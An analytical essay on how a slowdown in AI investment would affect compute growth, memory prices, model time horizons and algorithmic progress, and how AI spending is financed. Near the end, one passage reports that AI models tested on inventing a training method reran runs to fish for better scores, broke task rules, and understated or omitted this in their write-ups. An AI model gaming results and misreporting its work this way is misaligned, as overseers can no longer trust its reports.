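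So far, lead times have been about as long as Edelman and Ho expected, but investors have not waited, and companies are raising money for 2028 and ordering turbines for customers they don't have yet. Growth at the leading developers has been faster than the 2.2-fold trend. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimated that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, which was spending at an annual rate of almost $40 billion. The capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion campus in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to have more than twice the capacity of today's largest data centre by January 2028.

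Industry-wide figures look more like a slowdown. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. However, the first rush for chips after ChatGPT came in 2023, and it would have faded regardless of lead times. Epoch AI also sees hints of further slowing since then, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two chip generations.

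OpenAI and Anthropic could outgrow the industry because they started small. Together they used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If they have 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that they could grow only about as fast as the world's stock of chips. Quadrupling their compute each year would then require capex to more than double annually. The slowdown that Edelman and Ho predicted may therefore still come, but because of chip supply rather than investor caution.

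### The memory shortage

Factories can make only so many chips in the short run, so part of any extra spending raises prices. For example, if memory makers can produce 100 units a year, and AI companies spend $40 billion on memory while phone and computer makers spend $60 billion, each unit costs $1 billion. If AI companies then double their budget to $80 billion and the other buyers still spend $60 billion, the price rises to $1.4 billion. AI companies get 57 units instead of 40, or 43% more memory for twice the money, and the other buyers get 43 instead of 60.

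The real memory shortage has worked in much the same way. Data centres, phones and laptops all need DRAM, a device's working memory, and NAND, which stores data when the power is off. The market research firm IDC estimates that multiyear contracts and other firm orders for AI now take about half of the world's DRAM and NAND capacity (Faisal, 2026, *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More*). Alderson reports in *Is the AI compute crunch here* that the price of one common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025.

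IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise by about 29% in 2026 and by another 16.5% in 2027, to $682 (Gangwar, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, 2026). Part of this rise comes from cheap phones disappearing, which raises the average even if no other phone costs more. IDC expects sales of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Memory makes up as much as 64% of the cost of some cheap phones (Killian, *Budget smartphone market collapses under the weight of memory shortages*, 2026). Apple, Google and Samsung could add about $100 to the price of a premium phone, but a similar rise in costs can eliminate the profit on a $200 one. Google cut the memory in its basic Pixel 11 Pro models from 16 to 12 gigabytes (GlobalData, 2026).

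People are buying fewer devices as a result. IDC forecasts that phone shipments will fall by 14% in 2026 and 12.6% in 2027, to 953 million, the lowest number since 2012. It expects computer shipments to fall to 227 million in 2027, the lowest since 2005. Shipments of the main processors in phones are also down by nearly 20% in 2026, according to Wang (2026), in *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%*. Some of the compute in new data centres therefore takes the place of phones and laptops that would otherwise have been made.

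AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of DRAM placed right beside the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in quantity, and all three have effectively sold out, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The chip designers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, $30 billion more than in 2024, and high-bandwidth memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Some of that increase paid for more memory per chip rather than higher prices. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as its H200.

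High prices should eventually lead manufacturers to make more memory. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. But most new factories will not produce in volume before 2028, and IDC expects no relief until late that year. The new supply could arrive just as spending on AI levels off.

An earlier bottleneck shows that suppliers can catch up. In late 2024 and early 2025, the supply of AI chips was limited by advanced packaging, in which the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC joins processors and memory into one unit. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity during 2025, and the shortage moved to memory. Processors were easier to get, because the four designers used only about 12% of the most advanced production capacity and could outbid phone makers for more. Outbidding them will become harder as newer AI chips move to the same production lines as the best phone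 chips. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

Power is harder to take from other buyers. A company can outbid a phone maker for memory, but it cannot quickly get power to a site that lacks a transmission line. If chips arrive before the power does, the spending counts as capital expenditure but adds no working compute. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought AI chips equivalent to 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. The equivalent of 16 million H100s was running by then if chips take three months to go into service, or 12 million if they take six.

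### How chips lose value

A chip bought in 2025 can calculate as fast in 2028 as it did when new. Its value falls mainly because newer chips do more for the same money. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. At that rate, new hardware that matches a chip's performance would cost less than half as much two years later.

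Scarcity can keep the value of older chips up for a while. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a new H100 fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, even though much better chips had come on sale. Hourly rental prices for AI chips then rose by about 30% in early 2026. That spring Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, which opened in 2024, and part of its successor.

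A crash makes a working chip worth far less, but its owner still has little reason to switch it off, so it provides just as much compute as before. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and costs 30 cents an hour to run. If the rent falls to 50 cents, the owner may never recover the purchase price but still earns 20 cents an hour by keeping the chip on.

If a data centre has no spare electricity, each old chip takes power that a better one could use. If a new chip could earn $5 from the electricity that now earns $2, the owner may replace the old chip years before it wears out. Power shortages can therefore speed up retirements during a boom, when better chips are worth buying, but a bust would probably slow retirements down.

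### What a fall in spending does to the stock of compute

The amount of compute in the world at the end of a year is whatever survives from the year before plus whatever companies have added:

Kₜ = (1 − d) × Kₜ₋₁ + Iₜ × Pₜ

Here K is the stock of compute, d is the share of the old stock that owners retire during the year, I is spending, and P is the compute that a dollar buys.

The example uses TrendForce's spending totals of $465 billion in 2025, $957 billion in 2026 and $1,500 billion in 2027. These totals are not adjusted for inflation, so the example also uses Epoch AI's unadjusted growth rate for compute per dollar, 45% a year. One unit is the compute that $1 billion bought in 2025. The example leaves out chips bought before 2025 and assumes that none are retired.

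1. In 2025 companies add 465 units.
2. In 2026 they add 957 × 1.45, or about 1,388 units, which brings the stock to 1,853.
3. In 2027 they add 1,500 × 1.45², or about 3,154 units. The stock reaches 5,006, which is 2.7 times as large as a year earlier.

If spending falls by 10% in 2028, to $1,350 billion, it buys about 4,116 units, more than in 2027, because each dollar buys more. The stock still grows 1.8-fold. If spending halves instead, the stock grows about 1.5-fold.

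Leaving out the older chips greatly overstates growth in 2026 but hardly changes growth in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, which would mean 232 older units at the start. Including them lowers growth in 2028 from 1.82-fold to 1.79-fold after a 10% cut, and from 1.46-fold to 1.44-fold after a 50% cut.

The 45% is a weaker assumption. It covers only the chips, while the spending also pays for buildings, networks and power equipment. Progress has also come in spurts, with almost none until the middle of 2024 and then roughly a doubling each year. The data end in 2025, so they miss the higher memory prices of 2026. Spending grew 2.06-fold in 2026, while new compute was growing about 2.5-fold a year, which suggests that a dollar bought only about 20% more compute in 2026 than in 2025. This estimate is rough, partly because the 2.5-fold growth is an average since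 2024.

This table shows growth in the stock of compute under both assumptions and with faster retirement. The 25% annual retirement rate matches the rate at which Wachter and Wachter assume equipment loses value, and the 50% rate is deliberately extreme.

| Yearly gain in compute per dollar | Old compute retired each year | Growth in 2027 | Growth in 2028 if spending falls 10% | Growth in 2028 if spending halves |
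| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | None | 2.70× | 1.82× | 1.46× |
| 45% | 25% | 2.57× | 1.67× | 1.26× |
| 45% | 50% | 2.45× | 1.54× | 1.08× |
| 20% | None | 2.34× | 1.62× | 1.34× |
| 20% | 25% | 2.19× | 1.46× | 1.14× |
| 20% | 50% | 2.06× | 1.32× | 0.95× |

The stock of compute shrinks in only one of these cases, by about 5%. With a 45% gain and 25% retirement, companies would have to cut spending by about three quarters before the stock stopped growing. A fall in investment therefore slows the growth of compute long before it reduces the total.

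Most forecasters expect something milder than a halving. JPMorgan expects quarterly AI spending to level off in early 2028, Morgan Stanley expects cloud companies' capex to grow by 12% that year, and Vicky Redwood forecasts a fall in AI investment of only about 10%. Even so, a drop from 2.7-fold to 1.8-fold growth would be a large change for developers whose compute has been tripling or quadrupling every year.

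The equation leaves out two things that would soften the first year of a downturn. Data centres that companies paid for in 2026 and 2027 would still be opening in 2028. Lower spending would also ease the shortages, so memory would probably become cheaper and each dollar would buy more computing power. But lead times would also slow a recovery. If companies stop ordering transformers and factory equipment in 2028, they may be short of working data centres in 2030, even if money is plentiful again by then.

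### Who uses the compute, and for what

The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs smaller developers' models, open-weight models and the systems that choose advertisements and social media posts.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). How much they have depends on what they can afford and the contracts they have signed. Laboratories inside larger companies typically receive an allocation from the parent, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains, so they compete with its other businesses for compute. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, whose customers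 include Anthropic, a rival of Google DeepMind. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta divided its chips about equally between advanced AI and the systems that recommend content and advertisements.

Each developer then divides its share between research and development (R and D) and inference, which means running finished models for users. Besides training the model that goes on sale, Denain and Wu list R and D work such as experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and training models that the company never releases. Their Epoch AI study, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that this other work took most of the R and D compute spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers whose share listings had made their accounts public. R and D compute took 58% of all spending at Z.ai, according to Awesome Capital's *Compute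 costs more than talent in AI* (2026), which reposts Epoch AI's figures. According to the same figures, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, of which $6.8 billion went on compute of every kind. The two Chinese companies may not be typical of the American leaders, which have much larger budgets and far more users to serve.

Customers have been competing with researchers for chips. AI models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the number that the world's chips could produce with a given model is growing about 3.4-fold. Better software and smaller models will close part of this gap. A developer can deal with the rest by raising prices, limiting how much each customer uses, or taking chips from research. The first two reduce its sales now, and the third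 may leave it with a worse model next year.

A developer can also shift compute toward training. If its total compute doubles and the share it uses for training rises from 10% to 25%, its training compute grows fivefold. Edelman and Ho thought such a shift could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two after total growth had slowed. The share can't keep rising, because it can't exceed 100% and each increase leaves less compute for customers. After that, slower growth in total compute would also hold back training and experiments. In some projections in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), this delays new capabilities by years.

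## How computing power becomes capability, and what a slowdown costs in time

If a developer gets less computing power than it planned, its models will probably be weaker than planned, at least for a while. To estimate the delay, forecasters need a measure of models' capabilities and a theory of how computing power improves them.

The usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long a human expert would take on each of a set of software tasks, then has models attempt them. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed with a given reliability. A model with a 50% time horizon of five hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert five hours, though the model may need only minutes. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives 50% horizons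 of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and six hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025.

### From compute to time horizon

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker argue that if compute grows more slowly, time horizons will grow more slowly in the same proportion. Their horizon equation is

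Y = F(A × C)

Here Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used to train the model, and A is an algorithmic multiplier, which measures how much training methods have improved. If A doubles, a developer gets the same result from half the compute. F can be any smooth function.

Their research equation describes how methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that each improvement adds more to the difficulty of finding the next one.

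1. Dividing the research equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ. In the long run, algorithms therefore improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. One estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at 0.95, so if experimental compute quadrupled every year, algorithms would become about 3.7 times as efficient every year.
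2. In the horizon equation, the time horizon's growth rate equals the growth rate of training compute plus that of algorithms, multiplied by an elasticity, ε. This is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Their estimate is 0.454, which means that doubling training compute alone lengthens the horizon by 37%.
3. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of R and D compute, both grow at the same rate as the total. The time horizon's growth rate is then ε × (1 + λ/β) times the growth rate of R and D compute.
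4. From about 2019 to 2025, time horizons and R and D compute both grew at roughly constant rates. That is only possible if ε was constant too. The whole multiplier is then a fixed number, and halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Growth rates here are measured in doublings per year, so halving the growth rate of something that quadruples every year means that it doubles every year instead. With the estimates above, the multiplier is 0.454 × 1.95, or about 0.89, so the time horizon grows almost as fast as compute. This fits OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, when the two grew at nearly the same rate.

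The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- More training compute and better algorithms are interchangeable, so only their product matters.
- Experimental compute limits algorithmic progress, and the number and skill of researchers do not.
- Developers keep dividing their R and D compute between training and experiments in the same proportions.
- New compute leads to better algorithms and finished models without a delay.
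- The relationship that held up to 2025 continues to hold for much larger amounts of compute.

The assumption about researchers is the most contestable. It rules out a software-only singularity, in which AIs that do research improve AI software so fast that each advance speeds up the next, without more computing power. Including human researchers changes the result less. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year, and if that continued, halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. In a slump the company would probably also hire more slowly, which would bring the figure back towards 50%.

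The theory is also hard to check because compute and time horizons both grew steadily. Anything else that grew steadily over the same years, such as the number of people working on AI, would fit the time-horizon record about as well as compute does.

### A test on two families of models

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker therefore looked for models trained with different amounts of compute but the same algorithms. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 are model families that come in several sizes, and each developer used almost the same training methods across its family. If ε is constant, a graph of time horizon against training compute should be a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for both families.

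The test used 30 data points, each a time horizon for one model on one benchmark. The fit allowed each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, and a single slope explained most of the remaining variation, with an R² of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit).

The lines flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, so the largest one had the least text for its size. To correct for this, the researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have produced a model equally good at predicting text. The R² then rose to 0.949.

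The researchers acknowledge that this support is modest. The test included only two model families, and most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. Llama was measured directly on METR's tasks, but with less care than METR usually takes. The test also holds algorithms fixed, so it cannot show whether algorithmic progress depends on compute, which is the more disputed half of the theory.

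Some of the flattening may be real. The data better fit a curve in which each extra unit of compute helps a little less, with an R² of 0.972. Slowdowns would then delay progress more, because developers would need more compute to reach each new level of capability.

### How long the delays would be

The theory leads to a simple rule:

new doubling time = old doubling time × ln(old yearly growth) / ln(new yearly growth)

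In the earlier example, growth in the world's stock of compute drops from 2.70-fold a year to 1.82-fold if spending falls by 10%, or to 1.46-fold if spending halves. If time horizons double every six months when the stock grows 2.70-fold a year, they would double about every 10 months after the 10% cut and about every 16 months after the 50% cut.

This table shows how long models would take to go from a time horizon of one work week to horizons of four weeks (two doublings) and 64 weeks (six doublings) if the slower growth lasts.

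| Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time | Time to reach four weeks | Time to reach 64 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.70-fold | 6 months | 1 year | 3 years |
| 1.82-fold | 10 months | 1 year 8 months | 5 years |
| 1.46-fold | 16 months | 2 years 8 months | 8 years |

Cuts delay distant milestones most because every doubling on the way takes longer. The 10% cut delays the four-week milestone by eight months and the 64-week milestone by two years. If owners also retire a quarter of their old chips each year, the doubling time rises to 11 months after the 10% cut and to about two years after the 50% cut.

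A short slump would cause much less delay. If growth fell to 1.82-fold for one year and then returned to 2.70-fold, time horizons would go through 1.2 doublings in that year instead of two, and all later milestones would come about five months late. A year at 1.46-fold would delay them by seven or eight months. The International AI Safety Report 2026 considers slower progress plausible, and disappointing investment is one possible cause. In this model, the delay depends as much on how long the slump lasts as on how deep it is.

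These figures use the world's stock of compute as a proxy for the compute that leading developers use for R&D. Those developers' compute has been growing faster than the world's stock, and in a slump they could protect research by serving fewer customers. But a slump could also hurt them more than average if they depend on investors for cash.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker applied their theory to OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that a dollar would keep buying more compute at the 2018–2025 pace, and that growth after 2030 would continue at the rate forecast for 2029–2030. On this path, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then more slowly.

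The slowdown delays tasks that take a person a week by about two years, at 50% reliability. One-month tasks arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, one-month tasks arrive seven years late. (With the curved relationship, even the one-week milestone at 50% reliability comes seven years late.)

A compute slowdown delays a milestone longer when the milestone requires higher reliability, because models can do only much shorter tasks reliably. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of about 40 hours at 50% reliability but only about six hours at 80%. Closing that gap takes almost three doublings, and more of them happen at the slower pace if compute slows before developers reach a milestone at 80% reliability.

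### What happened in 2026

The OpenAI projection dates from 2025 and is best read as an illustration. Time horizons have since grown quickly, and compute spending has been tripling every year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic.

METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January and still found that time horizons had doubled every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. The newest models were already ahead of that trend. Cotra forecast in January that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too low.

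In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update found that the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the one-week figure refers to 50% reliability and the trend continues, models will manage four-week tasks by the middle of 2027. In the 2025 projection, models did not reach one-month tasks until 2029, even without a slowdown.

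Growth in compute can explain only part of this. A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year. If spending triples or quadruples in a year and each dollar buys 20% to 45% more compute, total compute grows to about 3.6 to 5.8 times its previous level. With a multiplier close to one, the theory predicts that time horizons will grow by about the same factor.

Part of the difference may be measurement error. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in the January version METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer. Developers may also have gotten a one-time boost by shifting more of their compute to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits this method with much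 of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

An unusually large training run can also bring progress forward. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers whether this explains Mythos Preview's jump in ability, since leaks described the model as part of a new, larger class. If the jump did come from extra spending on compute, Anthropic's progress may slow again when its training compute returns to trend.

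These results made the plateau claims that circulated in late 2025 out of date. Models have kept improving on broader measures too. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, against 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But compute kept growing throughout this period, so the results cannot show what would happen if it stopped growing.

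Time horizons may also exaggerate how much useful work models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmarks with data on real work inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. A two-year delay in the time horizon could therefore correspond to a very different delay in research that requires judgement.

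### Do better algorithms need more compute?

A common objection to the theory is that good ideas are easy to come by, so developers could offset a compute shortage by inventing more efficient methods. The theory does attribute a lot of progress to algorithms. Its estimates imply that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year, though the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37 times.

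Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated where such gains come from in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that language models needed 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two each, and all the improvements tested reduced it by less than a factor of ten together. Other improvements, which they estimated from published research, contributed less than another factor of ten at small scale.

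They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. The researchers extrapolate that the gap was about 77-fold at the amounts of compute developers used in 2017. The transformer's advantage was therefore larger for developers with more compute.

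The reconstructed total gain by 2023 is 3,360-fold. Switching to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text contributed another factor of 3.7. Together, they account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The benefit of both grows with scale, so much of what looks like steady invention may have come from developers using the same few inventions with more compute.

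This gives a second reason to expect algorithmic progress to slow along with compute. Researchers need compute to find new methods, and developers also need it to benefit fully from existing ones. But the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by modern standards. The results for 2023 rely on extrapolation. The reconstruction also falls well short of 22,000-fold and leaves out reinforcement learning after the initial training.

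The pattern may also reflect what researchers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that they developed methods suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If that growth stopped, they might look for methods that work better with a fixed amount of compute.

The same work shows an extreme case in which that is impossible. Suppose capability is A × T, where A measures how good the algorithms are and T is training compute, but increases in A stop helping once A reaches T. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, because the developer doesn't have enough compute to use the better algorithms.

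Researchers could also make better use of scarce compute by choosing experiments more carefully, or by running small ones and predicting the results at full size (Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*). If a developer can learn as much from each experiment at a thousandth of full size, the same compute can run 1,000 times as many.

The history that Gundlach and colleagues describe shows how small experiments can mislead. An influential rule from 2020 was to spend extra compute mostly on larger models and less on extra text. Later studies found that the rule was wrong, partly because the experiments behind it had used models that were too small. The better rule, which accounts for the 3.7-fold gain, replaced it in 2022. A small experiment would also have understated the transformer's advantage. Careful use of small experiments can probably reduce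 the effect of a compute shortage, but developers can confirm the value of some of the best ideas only at large scale.

### Could AI researchers replace the missing compute?

AI that does research could weaken the link between investment and AI progress much more than careful planning could. Each improvement would make it cheaper to run more AI researchers, which would find further improvements. It is unclear whether a huge increase in research labour would help if compute for experiments stayed the same.

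Whitfill and Wu describe research effort with a standard economic formula:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is labour from humans or AI, and γ is the weight on compute. The number σ measures how easily labour can replace compute. Suppose compute and labour have equal weight, and AI multiplies labour by 1,000 while compute stays fixed. If σ is 2, research effort rises about 266-fold. If σ is 0.5, it only about doubles, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it.

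When σ is below 1, a software-only singularity therefore requires improvements to become easier to find as algorithms get better, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. The condition is much weaker when σ is above 1, requiring only that λ/β in the research equation be greater than 1. The OpenAI estimate of 0.95 is just under that threshold, but it is too uncertain to show whether the condition is met.

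To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages during this period. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, compute and employees are probably easy to substitute for each other. The resulting estimate was σ = 2.58.

But larger models also require larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimate, counting the experiments a company could run near the scale of its best models. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages, even though a unit of compute had become cheaper. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

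The two estimates support opposite conclusions about a software-only singularity, and the data cannot show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. The later time-horizon study, which Whitfill also co-wrote, assumes in one calculation that training takes a tenth of R&D compute, which would make experiments nine times as large as training. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, the estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong.

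### How much AI has sped up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

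METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from all developers. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speedup to AI assistance, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

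This is the strongest evidence that progress has begun to depend less on compute. But outsiders cannot check much of it. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The acceleration also happened while Anthropic's compute was growing fast, and a company with plenty of compute for experiments may get much more from AI assistants than one that has just cut its budget.

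Other estimates show how a large gain in one kind of work can produce a smaller gain in overall progress. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if the new code is as good as the old, each researcher's output more than doubled, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

*My picture of the present in AI* starts with AI making engineers 1.6 times as fast and estimates that this makes overall AI progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour and experiments also need compute. Better algorithms also account for only about 60% to 80% of progress, and the rest comes from sources such as larger training runs and more data.

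Published results do not show a surge in algorithmic discovery either. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds a sharp rise in the discovery of software vulnerabilities and some acceleration in mathematics, but no dramatic acceleration in the discovery of optimisations. However, AI companies could be keeping their best optimisations secret.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a useful training method on their own. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips, but no internet access, to improve on a strong existing method for further training a model after its initial training. For comparison, it used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen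 the SDPO paper.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method made training much slower. After adjusting for this and leaving out gains that broke the rules, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%. Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying methods it already had access to. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both models also overstated their results. They reran nearly identical training runs so that random variation would produce a better score. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all in its own. People would have to check all such work carefully, which would use up some of the time that automation was supposed to save.

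The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of newer models, but they still failed to match its result. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. Fable 5.1 stopped trying to rebuild it after several failed experiments. Fable 5 fell short even when given the paper's text. The models therefore had trouble both implementing a known idea and coming up with a new one.

This tested one technique, and Owen and Bye expect models to improve quickly at such tasks. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two other case studies. The results are compatible with METR's assessment of Anthropic, since AI can speed up engineering and well-defined experiments long before it can run a research project alone. Together, these findings suggest developers could make up for part of a compute shortage today, but probably not most of it.

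More capable AI researchers would still need chips to run on. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers equals inference compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, divided by the compute needed to run one researcher. If a developer can run 100,000 of them and a slump forces it to give up half of its inference compute, it can then run only 50,000. It also has less compute for training and experiments. If better algorithms halve the compute each researcher needs, the developer can run 100,000 again without buying more chips. Progress could continue through a long slump only if AI researchers found such savings faster than the budget shrank.

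## How a market fall reaches AI developers

A fall in share prices affects AI developers indirectly, when the people who pay for their computing power become unable or unwilling to keep paying. How soon that happens depends on where the money comes from.

### Who pays, and how each source can fail

Operating cash is the safest source of funding in a market fall because it shrinks only if customers buy less advertising, software or cloud computing. But it no longer covers the companies' spending. The European Central Bank (ECB) found that free cash flow turned negative in 2026 at most US hyperscalers, as Croucher (2026) reports in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*. The companies now need funding from outsiders who share their optimism.

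Companies can raise outside money by selling shares. *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* (Colliander, 2026) reports that ECB staff expect US share listings to raise about $212 billion in 2026, up from about $44 billion in 2025. When share prices fall, selling the same stake in a company raises less money, so many owners prefer to wait. By mid-October, SoftBank's SB Energy and the Australian company Firmus Grid had postponed or shelved their listings, according to the South Korean site iNews24 (Jeong, 2026).

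Hyperscalers have strong enough credit ratings to sell investment-grade bonds, and they sold more than $200 billion of them on the US market in 2026. A market fall leaves the interest on existing bonds unchanged but makes new borrowing more expensive. The ECB found that investors were already charging hyperscalers more than other companies with the same ratings, possibly because they consider the ratings too generous. Christine Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, wrote that the large bond sales had themselves raised the hyperscalers' borrowing costs.

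Weaker borrowers can lose almost all access to the bond market. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that worldwide sales of AI debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. A few big deals can swing a monthly total, but other signs of strain followed. In October, CoreWeave owed about $50 billion and one of its bonds yielded around 15%, according to *Data Center Stocks Fall as Investors Reassess AI Expansion Timeline* (EconoTimes, 2026).

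Private credit funds lend directly to companies, often with money from insurers and pension funds. In January, *Financing the AI boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, described their role in AI as growing rapidly but judged the risks to the financial system moderate. Torsten Sløk (2026), chief economist at Apollo, argues that long-term money makes this boom steadier than earlier ones. Bank depositors can withdraw their money overnight, but a pension fund that owes its members money in 20 years can afford to hold the debt of a data centre that lasts 20 years. (Apollo is itself a large private lender.)

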